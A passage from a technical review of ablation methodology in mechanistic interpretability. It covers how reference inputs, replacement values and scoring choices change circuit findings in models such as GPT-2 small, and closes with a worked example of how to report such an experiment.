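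Wu and colleagues go further and say that well-supported examples of dormant pathways would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". That seems right as a claim about the network's weights, which contain the connections that the patch uses. But in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the second unit is always 0 on natural inputs, so it belongs in an explanation of how someone could change the network's output but not in an explanation of how the network normally copies its input.

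## How the reference inputs set the population an effect describes

When a researcher replaces a component's activation with one from a real input, the new value is something the component can produce naturally. The researcher still has to choose which inputs to use, and that choice partly determines what the experiment measures.

Let x be an input from the evaluation distribution and x′ an input from the reference distribution. The effect of resample ablation is a double average:

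effect = average over x and over x′ of [ g(M(x | do(A = A(x′)))) − g(M(x)) ]

McGrath and colleagues point out that choosing the reference inputs lets researchers control for properties that might otherwise confound the results.

Changing either distribution can change the effect. Suppose every prompt is a question or a statement, and the table shows how far the score falls for each combination.

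| | Activation from a question | Activation from a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated on a question | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluated on a statement | 4 | 0 |

For the same network and component, the average fall is 1.5 when the reference inputs and the evaluation prompts are each half questions and half statements. It is 1 when the reference inputs are all statements and the evaluation prompts are still mixed, and 2 when the reference inputs are mixed and the evaluation prompts are all statements.

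The reference inputs can reverse a comparison between two methods. In the two-value network, a is 1 or 3 on the evaluation inputs, and the output, (a − 2)², is always 1. If the reference activations come from other inputs, on which a is equally often 1 or 5, their mean is 3. Mean ablation then leaves the output at (3 − 2)² = 1, while resampling raises its average to (1 + 9)/2 = 5.

| Reference activations | Output after mean ablation | Average output after resampling |
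|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 5 | 1 | 5 |

With the original reference inputs, only mean ablation changes the output. With the new ones, only resampling does.

### What an ablation deletes and what it keeps

Miller and colleagues give a rule for both methods: they delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve the information that is constant across them. To see why, write the activation as

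A(x) = c + v(x)

where c is the average over the reference inputs and v(x) is the rest. Mean ablation inserts c. Resampling inserts c + v(x′), and v(x′) has nothing to do with the current input. Either way c remains and v(x) is lost.

If the evaluation inputs have a different average from the reference inputs, mean ablation also replaces their constant part with that of the reference inputs. In the two-value network, removing the variation around the evaluation average of 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Moving the constant from 2 to the reference average of 3 raises the output back to 1. Mean ablation appears to have no effect because these two changes cancel.

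### Reference inputs for the indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues chose ABC prompts as their reference inputs because every indirect-object prompt repeats a name. An average over indirect-object prompts would therefore preserve the information that a name is repeated, which helps with the task. No name occurs twice in an ABC prompt, so an average over ABC prompts does not contain this signal. It does preserve the grammar that the ABC prompts share and the information that a name should come next.

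General text, such as random passages from the web, shares much less. Applying the rule to three possible reference sets gives the following:

| Information in the activation | Mean over indirect-object prompts | Mean over ABC prompts | Mean over general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names appear | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| One name occurs twice | kept | deleted | deleted |
| A name should come next | kept | kept | mostly deleted |
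| Grammatical role of the current word | kept within a template | kept within a template | mostly deleted |

Suppose that whenever a name should come next, a head adds 4 to the logit of every name and 1 more to the logit of the correct name. Suppose also that it adds almost nothing on average in general text. Replacing its output with the ABC average lowers the correct name's logit by 1. Replacing it with the general-text average lowers the correct name's logit by 5 and the other name's by 4. The logit difference falls by 1 in both cases, so a researcher who uses only that score would see no difference between the reference sets. A measure that covers the whole vocabulary would show much more damage with general text, because words that are not names would become more likely.

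ABC prompts are suitable for studying how GPT-2 small chooses between the names. Measuring what the model would lose if the head stopped responding to its input altogether requires a broader reference set. *MIB* states that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces one name with a random name, the experiment studies how the model prefers the indirect object to a random name, rather than how it produces the indirect object in the first place.

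Li and Janson tested a smaller change of reference set, from indirect-object prompts to prompts with random distinct names. The average loss gap from mean ablation hardly changed, and the ranking of components moved only slightly closer to the ranking from matched-counterfactual ablation. So Wang and colleagues' concern about repeated names seems to matter little when a researcher ablates one component at a time. It could matter more when ablating everything outside a circuit, because the repeated-name signal could then survive in many components at once. Switching to general text would also change more than this one signal, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of that switch.

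### Averages by position and small samples

An activation usually depends on its position in the prompt, so the researcher must decide which positions to average together. In Wang and colleagues' templates, the same position can hold a verb in one sentence and a name in another, so they average each position separately within each template. The average then retains information about the word's grammatical role.

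Averaging across positions can cause damage that has nothing to do with the input. Suppose a component always writes 1 at one position and 5 at the next, whatever the prompt. A separate average for each position would leave both values unchanged, but a pooled average would replace both with 3. The component would seem to carry information about the prompt when it only marks position.

Separate averages for each position have a different weakness when prompts vary in length. Li and Janson average over 20,000 prompts, but few of them reach the last positions. If only one prompt has a 21st token, the average at position 21 is that prompt's own activation. Ablating the component there does nothing on that prompt, and the replacement, which is meant to be uninformative, identifies the prompt exactly. Li and Janson avoid this by using separate averages only for positions before the end of the shortest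 prompt and pooling the later positions.

Li and Janson also leave the padding token at the start of each prompt unchanged. Its activation is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the current prompt, but attention heads may use it when no other token stands out. When resampling, if the borrowed prompt is longer than the current one, they use only its first tokens, and if it is shorter, they pad it on the left.

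A small reference sample makes the mean itself uncertain. If the reference activations have mean μ and variance v, and the researcher averages n of them chosen at random, the expected output of the two-value network after mean ablation is

(μ − 2)² + v/n

For the activations 1 and 5, this is 1 + 4/n. With one reference input it is 5, the same as the average for resampling. With four inputs it is 2, and with a hundred it is 1.04. Mean ablation with a small sample therefore behaves partly like resampling.

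A small reference sample can also leak information about the current input. If that input is one of ten in the sample, a tenth of its own activation remains in the average. Keeping the evaluation inputs out of the reference sample avoids this, even if both come from the same distribution.

### Marginal and conditional resampling

Resample ablation as described so far is marginal, because the replacement can come from any reference input. Conditional resampling draws the replacement only from inputs that share a chosen feature with the current one, such as its template. Conditioning makes the replacement more compatible with the rest of the network, but it can preserve the information that the ablation should remove.

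Suppose component A and another component Z each carry a yes-or-no signal. Both answers are equally common, and the two components agree on 90% of inputs. Under marginal resampling, the new value of A contradicts Z half the time. If the researcher draws only from inputs with the same value of Z, the contradiction rate falls to its natural level of 10%. But the probability that the new value of A equals the old one is now

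0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

compared with 0.5 under marginal resampling. If A and Z always agreed, conditional resampling would never change A, and the component would look irrelevant even if the output depended on it entirely.

Li and Janson argue that the inside of a network is close to this extreme, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. Conditioning on all of them would return nearly the original activation. For the same reason, almost any real change to one neuron creates a combination of values the network would not produce, so they do not think researchers can require every intervention to stay in distribution. They instead ask whether the replacement gives the later computation misleading information.

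Researchers who ablate parts of an input have more options for compromise. Li and Janson cite one study that sampled a replacement pixel using only the surrounding patch of the image, and another that filled in the missing part with a generative model. Matched-counterfactual ablation is a similar compromise for activations, since most of the prompt stays the same.

The same trade-off appears when ablating several components together. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are always equal, both 1 or both 3 with equal probability, and the output is (a₁ − a₂)². Taking both values from the same reference input leaves the output at 0. Taking them from separately drawn inputs makes them differ half the time, which raises the average output to 2. Separate draws break the relationship between the components as well as their link to the current input. Causal scrubbing avoids this for the components hypothesized not to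 matter by taking all of their activations from one input.

### The same dispute over Shapley values

Researchers had a similar argument about Shapley values, a way of dividing the credit for a prediction among the model's input features. The method starts with no features known and adds the actual values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when its value is added, averaged over all possible orders. At each step, the researcher has to decide how to fill in the features still missing.

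The theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for calculating Shapley values, fills in unknown features conditionally, using values that tend to occur with the known ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this is a mistake. Their example has two features that are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally common, and a model F that outputs the first feature. On the input (1, 1), F outputs 1, which is 0.5 above its average output. Conditional Shapley values split this difference equally, assigning 0.25 to each feature, even though F ignores the second one. The second feature gets a share because knowing it reveals the first.

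Marginal Shapley values are computed by filling in the missing features without regard to the known ones, and they assign the full 0.5 to the first feature. Janzing and colleagues justify this with Pearl's do-operator, since setting one input of a program does not change its other inputs, even when the corresponding quantities in the world are related. SHAP originally used marginal values to approximate conditional ones, but Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal values conceptually better.

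*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites the opposing argument that marginal values can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. For example, let model G be the same as F except that it outputs 11 on (1, 0), an input that never occurs.

| Model | Marginal credit for features 1 and 2 | Conditional credit for features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| G | 3 and −2.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

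F and G make the same predictions on every input that occurs, but their marginal values differ greatly. Their conditional values are the same, but give credit to a feature that F does not use.

*Causal Shapley Values* proposes another version that accounts for the causal relationships between features. For example, if the second feature causes the first in the world, changing the second also changes the first, so the second should get credit for its total effect on the prediction. This version is a reasonable answer to a question about the world, whereas Janzing and colleagues ask about the program.

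Ablation experiments also study the program, which is a reason to favour marginal resampling. But a network's response to an impossible combination of activations can be as uninformative about its normal behaviour as G's output on (1, 0). Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing at least lets us ask how much of the effect comes from such a response.

### Average effects and populations

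In causal inference, an average effect is defined for a particular population. A drug trial estimates the average effect among the kinds of patients who took part, and the average may differ in a hospital with older patients. Similarly, in the cholesterol example, the observed rate of heart disease at medium cholesterol depended on the local mix of HDL and LDL.

The population in an ablation experiment is a set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues describe the result of an activation patch or ablation as a claim about an average change over that set. They refer researchers to the theory of transportability, which establishes when a causal effect found in one population also holds in another. In the published claims they studied, researchers commonly generalised results from a single distribution beyond the inputs they had tested.

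In simple cases, a researcher can calculate the effect in a new population. If an ablation lowers the score by 4 on questions and by 0 on statements, the average fall is 0.4 when 10% of prompts are questions and 3.6 when 90% are. This calculation requires that the effect on each type of prompt be the same in both populations and that the original experiment included every type in the new population. With resample ablation, the reference inputs must also stay the same, because drawing them from the new population would change both averages in the formula.

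Researchers who study networks have an advantage over doctors because they can usually repeat the experiment on new prompts, but it is hard to know which prompts to try. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) asks whether a causal variable might exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. According to the paper, this question becomes more pressing as methods for finding such variables become more powerful and therefore more likely to overfit.

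### Evidence on transfer to new inputs

Some results do hold for quite different inputs. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave the language model Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C. They measured how the balance between the symbols changed the model's preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct. They then searched for small sets of attention heads that carried this effect.

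Li and colleagues selected heads by comparing 50 Bs with 150, and these heads also mattered for other counts. Setting them to zero removed 61% to 84% of the effect on new pairs of counts, depending on the order of the symbols. The researchers also tested heads from the symbolic prompts on a task in ordinary language, in which the model read sixteen reports and judged whether more of them supported one state, such as "open", than the other. Ablating eight heads selected only on symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for ablating random sets of the same size from the same layers.

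Transfer was much less reliable when the order of the symbols changed. For this test, Li and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the opposite balance of symbols, and scored how closely the replacement reproduced the original effect. A score of 1 is an exact match, 0 is no better than leaving the heads alone, and a negative score is worse. When they selected eight heads on one ordering and tested them on another, the scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89.

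The successful transfer to ordinary language shows that the same heads matter in both settings, but not that they carry the same activations. When Li and colleagues used patching in the language task, they took the replacement values from language prompts, not symbolic ones.

Circuits often fail to transfer between versions of a single task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 versions of four common tasks by changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a separate circuit for each version in up to three language models, then tested each circuit on other versions. They counted a transfer as failed only if the circuit did worse than the new version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

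| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding an item in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The prompts in the box task list which item is in which box, then end with an unfinished sentence about what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first item scored 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than ablating everything. Each prompt needs a counterfactual prompt to supply the replacement values, so changing which item the prompts ask about probably changes the reference inputs as well as the evaluation inputs. The scores do not show how much each change contributes to the drop.

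A high average score can also hide differences within a population. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using an equal mix of addition problems and box prompts. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and one found on the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit mostly combined connections from the two separate circuits, so its good scores did not show that the tasks shared a mechanism.

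Another approach is to repeat the circuit search on new inputs and check whether the same components appear. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers, using a method that leaves out components whose selection is sensitive to changes in the data. Its circuits overlapped more across shifted datasets than circuits from standard methods did, although results for one dataset varied widely.

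Low overlap between circuits is weak evidence that a network uses different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from an earlier sequence, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but so did circuits from repeated searches on the same frequency group. Connections specific to one group also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

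Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method found differences in both the circuits' structure and their performance. The method is therefore unlikely to have missed a large difference between rare and common tokens.

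Rai and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Makou and colleagues changed how common the tokens were but kept the task and its structure the same. Rai and colleagues also changed features such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the item in question, which could plausibly require a different computation. *MIB* tests circuits for the indirect-object task on names and objects absent from its public data. This is a useful check against fitting particular words, but a circuit could pass it and still fail on a different sentence structure.

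## How much findings change with the ablation, and how to report one

A common test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the indirect-object task kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference between the right and wrong names. In 2024, Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable settings and got scores above 100% with some and below 0% with others. A score above 100% means that the difference is larger in the ablated network than in the intact one, and a negative score means that the ablated network gives the wrong name the higher logit.

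### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues describe a circuit test by six choices.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | heads and MLP layers, neurons, sparse features | attention heads |
| Type of component | whole components, single connections, or full paths from input to output | whole components |
| Replacement value | zero, noise, mean, or an activation from another prompt | mean |
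| Token positions | all or selected | selected |
| Direction | remove information from a normal run, or restore it to a corrupted one | remove |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. For the three language-model circuits they tested, their "resample ablation" is matched-counterfactual ablation, because the replacement values come from a prompt with the same format as the original.

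It is easy to overlook the choice of direction, which is whether to remove components from a normal run or restore them in a corrupted one. When Wang and colleagues removed the three Name Mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Asiaee instead ran the model on corrupted prompts and restored three Name Mover heads to their normal activations, which recovered about 96% of the lost score. Both results can hold because other heads take over when the Name Movers are missing, but someone who saw only one could badly misjudge how much the model depends on the three heads.

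Several other settings changed the indirect-object circuit's score:

- Ablating single connections gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole components. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. The test that best fits this description gave a median score well above 100%.
- Matched activations gave lower scores than means. The difference was statistically significant for whole components but not for connections.
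- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at selected ones, lowered the score.
- The score rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. The noise in so small a sample may explain the lower score.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

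Dividing the averages seems safer, because a prompt on which the model is nearly undecided can't dominate the result. If the intact model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%, and Miller and colleagues found outliers of this size. However, a ratio of averages hides how much prompts differ. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

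The replacement value can also change the bottom of the scale, which is the model's score when every component is ablated. In another of their tests, the language model Pythia-2.8B was tested on whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When every component was replaced by its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When the replacements instead came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations carried a wrong answer.

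*MIB*, the interpretability benchmark, corrects for this by subtracting the score of the fully ablated model:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (intact model − everything ablated)

If the intact model were always right and a circuit were right 60% of the time, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.4 with means and 0.6 with the borrowed activations. The correction gives 0 and 1 the same meaning for both ablation values, but it doesn't make the two tests equally hard, because the borrowed activations add misleading information while means only remove information.

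### A network whose circuit is known

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the right circuit, so it is hard to tell whether a low score means the circuit is bad or the test is unsuitable. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so that the network carries out a known algorithm exactly.

One of their programs reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The compiled network has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP layer, but between the input and the output it uses only the first MLP layer and the second head.

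The dispute is about the connection from the input straight to the second head. The only information on it that the head uses is the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

- Zero ablation destroys the position information. The head needs it, so the output changes and the connection belongs to the circuit.
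- An activation from another string carries the same position information. Nothing changes, so the connection does not belong to the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues (2023) had used this network, and another that reverses a sequence, to test three algorithms that search for circuits. The first, ACDC, works backwards from the output, ablating one connection at a time. The second learns by gradient descent which components it can ablate, and the third estimates each component's importance from gradients. All three replaced activations with ones from other inputs, or approximated doing so, but Conmy and colleagues compared the results with the connections needed under zero ablation. By that standard, every algorithm missed part of the circuit.

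Miller and colleagues adapted the second and third algorithms to score connections, and compared the results of all three with the connections needed when the replacement value comes from another input. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly in both networks. The earlier failures therefore came from a mismatch between two definitions of the circuit. The networks are tiny and artificial, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the algorithms work on language models. But it shows that a task and a set of prompts are not enough to define a correct circuit, even when someone knows everything about how the network works.

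*MIB* makes a similar comparison for trained models. It searched for circuits with a fast gradient-based method, replacing activations with matched activations, means or optimised constants. It then measured how far the circuits' faithfulness was from 1 across a range of circuit sizes, with matched activations as the replacement in every case. The first three rows below give this distance, where 0 is best.

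| Test | Matched | Mean | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Network with a known circuit (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Matched activations beat means in all eleven combinations of model and task. *MIB* notes that this is expected, partly because the search and the evaluation used the same kind of ablation. The scores in the last row avoid this advantage because they compare the selected connections with those of a circuit that the researchers had trained into a network (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On this test, the matched search did slightly worse than the other two. A difference of 0.05 in one network can't establish that means are better, but the large lead of matched activations in GPT-2 small may come mostly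 from testing circuits with the same kind of ablation used to find them.

### Findings that depended on the ablation

Small circuits may be especially sensitive to the choice of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) further trains language models so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, and tests these circuits with matched activations. With mean activations instead, two circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92. The circuits that withstood a change of ablation generally kept most of the network's connections. This is plausible because a test of a very small circuit replaces almost everything else, and many small disturbances can add up.

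The type of component ablated can matter as much as the ablation value. Makou and colleagues tested the connections that appeared in their circuits for every token-frequency group. When they kept only those connections, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. When they kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one of them, accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99. In the largest model, the difference between the two accuracies was 0.85.

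The indirect-object circuit showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher when researchers ablated connections, so neither test always gives the higher score. Extra connections can carry useful information, but they can also feed into heads that lower the right answer's logit.

Makou and colleagues also found a small effect that they attribute to the ablation itself. With matched activations, connections specific to one frequency group helped that group more than the others by about 0.02 to 0.03 in accuracy, and this difference was statistically significant in all five models. With zeros the difference was at most 0.012, and with means it was not significant in any model.

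That evidence is weaker than it looks. Zero ablation reduced the three largest models almost to chance, which left little room for any advantage to appear. With mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was 0.05 to 0.07, larger than with matched activations but too variable to be significant. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, and the results do not show that it is zero. Most of the benefit was still common to all groups in every model and with every ablation value that left the circuits working.

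Changing the ablation value can also make two tests of the same circuit disagree. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) studies how language models adapt to languages with little training data. It replaces ablated heads with means for its main results and with zeros as a check. One test keeps only the circuit's heads, and the other removes only those heads. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with all other heads set to zero, a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" preserved more accuracy than the circuit on several languages. But removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit.

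The study suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed some that interfered with the task, or that the model had other ways to do it. A researcher who ran only the first test with zeros could easily have preferred the wrong set of heads.

### Findings that survived a change of value

Some conclusions are much more stable. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task, or whether ablating another task's circuit would do just as much harm. They studied six tasks in five language models with up to 4 billion weights. They used each of two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to find circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers and circuits made of single MLP neurons.

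Li and Subramani measured necessity and the specificity gap. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating a circuit instead of a random set of the same size and mix of components, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The main results use zeros as the ablation values. They then repeated the measurements with means over corrupted prompts for the task.

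| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With both zero and mean ablation, circuits of heads and MLP layers are barely specific to their tasks, while circuits of neurons are clearly specific. The difference between the two kinds of circuit is far larger than any difference between zero and mean ablation.

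The design probably helps. Both measures take the difference in damage between two ablations that use the same replacement value, so damage unrelated to the circuit partly cancels, as it does with size-matched nulls. In the co-ablation study of backup heads, the difference between two ablations also gave more stable results than a single ablation.

This stability has limits. Li and Subramani changed the ablation value when they measured the circuits, not when they searched for them. Averages over tasks and models also hide larger changes. For example, the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.48 with zero ablation to 0.39 with mean ablation.

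Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found one conclusion that held on one task but not on another when the ablation changed. They tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. For each circuit, they measured how often it gave the model's answer when the model was right, and how often it gave the same wrong answer when the model was wrong. The table shows the first percentage minus the second, in percentage points. Their resampling ablation uses a prompt built from the same template or format, so the table lists it as matched.

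| Task and circuit | Mean | Matched | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, hand-built | 84.3 | 50.5 | 90.0 |
| Indirect object, ACDC | 85.5 | 66.8 | 91.6 |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG | 57.4 | 46.4 | 55.8 |
| Indirect object, Edge Pruning | 86.9 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Python documentation, hand-built | 41.3 | 8.2 | 39.1 |
| Python documentation, larger ACDC circuit | 14.4 | 15.4 | 41.9 |
| Python documentation, smaller ACDC circuit | 37.6 | 17.1 | 39.8 |
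| Python documentation, EAP-IG | −3.8 | 0.0 | 29.9 |

On the indirect-object task, every circuit reproduced the model's successes much better than its errors with all three ablation values. On the Python task, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly better than successes with means (69% against 66%) and both equally well with matched activations. With optimised constants, it reproduced successes much better than errors (about 90% against 60%). A study that used only one value could have reported a negative gap, no gap or a large positive gap for this circuit.

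A smaller gap is not always an improvement. With matched activations, the gap for the hand-built Python circuit fell from 41.3 to 8.2, mainly because the circuit reproduced 47.2% of successes instead of 77.1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both percentages as well as the gap.

Matched activations also reduced the gap for the hand-built indirect-object circuit, and random noise doesn't explain the reduction. The circuit reproduced 40.6% of the model's errors but gave the wrong name on only about 9% of the prompts that the model got right. With only two names to choose from, a circuit that flips its answers at random will reproduce some errors by accident, but at that rate it would reproduce only about 9% of them. Errors may also be easier to flip because the model is often nearly undecided on them. However, the gap remained in every indirect-object test when Zhang and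 colleagues compared successes and errors on which the model was about equally decided.

They also added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the hand-built circuit. This raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% with means, and from 40.9% to 60.9% with matched activations. The improvement was about three times as large with means.

### Matching the ablation to the claim

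These results suggest that researchers should write down their claim before choosing the replacement value. Miller and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which task the circuit should perform. They suggest using zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines whether to output a name at all, and means over the ABC prompts if it only has to select the right name once a name is due.

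A mean over general text would serve much the same purpose as zeros without relying on an arbitrary zero point. More generally, different claims about an attention head require different ablations:

| Claim | Suitable value | Reference inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The model would still work if someone deleted the head | zero | none |
| The head carries information about which name occurs twice | matched | prompts that differ only in the repetition |
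| The model needs the head to respond to its input | optimised constant, with the mean as a check | the task's own prompts |
| It matters which input the head's activation comes from | resampled | the task's own prompts |

The evaluation inputs should also fit the claim. Fifteen templates are enough for a claim about those templates, but they are a narrow sample for a claim about English sentences with two names.

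Reporting results for several ablation values shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of value. If the results differ, the full range is more informative than an average, as with the possible answers to the cholesterol question. Agreement is most convincing when the values remove information in different ways. Means and matched activations from the same ABC prompts can agree because both miss the same effects. A control, such as a random circuit of the same size, helps separate the circuit's contribution from general damage.

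### Declaring the interventions in advance

A researcher who tries many settings can report the one that looks best, even without meaning to. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, therefore first fixes the score and the distributions of inputs and interventions.

Asiaee shows how much the choice of interventions can matter by comparing a small image classifier with compressed versions of it. Each test swapped hidden-unit activations between two images, choosing each unit with probability p, and checked whether the original and compressed networks still gave the same answer. A compressed version with 256 of the 512 hidden units agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests at p = 0.1 but in only 68.9% at p = 0.5. These results support different claims. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small family of intervention distributions, such as a weak one and a strong one.

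Fixing the target doesn't stop a researcher from checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the researcher chooses the sample size beforehand. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which have at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every sample size at once. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple interval after n tests extends this far on either side of the estimate:

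√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the permitted chance of error, 0.05 for a 95% interval. To allow for checking after every test, the simplest sequence divides δ among all possible sample sizes, giving 6δ/(π²n²) to sample size n. After 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single check. A more complex sequence that adapts to how much the scores vary reduced the margin to about 0.005 for circuits on the indirect-object task.

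The method also lets researchers test likely failures more often without distorting the result. Suppose one type of intervention makes up 10% of the declared distribution and always scores 0, while the rest always score 1. The true average is 0.9. If half the tests use the first type, the plain average is 0.5. Weighting those tests by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the others by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 restores the average to 0.9. If the researcher also scans many components and picks the best, a simple correction is to divide δ by the number of components.

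Asiaee states that a precise estimate does not show that the score captures the mechanism of interest. The circuit experiments also limit each prompt's recovery to between 0% and 100%, so a prompt with 150% recovery counts as 100%. This keeps high and low scores from cancelling out, but it would also hide the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

### An example of a report

Using Zhang and colleagues' results for the hand-built indirect-object circuit, a short report could look like this:

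| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | 26 attention heads at stated positions are enough to reproduce GPT-2 small's choice between the two names. |
| Ablation | Replace all other attention-head outputs during a normal run. Leave the MLP layers active. |
| Evaluation inputs | Prompts from 15 templates in both name orders: 10,000 that the model gets right and all 884 errors from a pool of 100,000, weighted to represent the pool. |
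| Reference inputs | ABC prompts with the same template. For the optimised constants, 13,000 separate indirect-object prompts. |
| Replacement values | Mean as the main value, as in the original study, with matched and optimised values as checks. |
| Scores | Share of the logit difference kept, where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the intact model. Agreement with the model's right answers and with its errors. |
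| Result with means | 0.96 of the logit difference, 99.5% of right answers, 15.2% of errors |
| Result with matched activations | 0.64 of the logit difference, 91.2% of right answers, 40.6% of errors |
| Result with optimised constants | 0.91 of the logit difference, about 100% of right answers, 10.0% of errors |
| 95% interval for the gap between right answers and errors | Mean: 82.0 to 86.6 points. Matched: 47.1 to 54.0. Optimised: 87.9 to 91.9. |
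| Conclusion | The claim holds for most prompts that the model gets right, but not for its errors. The share of the logit difference kept depends on the replacement value. |

The claim covers only the choice between two names, because all three values can preserve the information that a name should come next.
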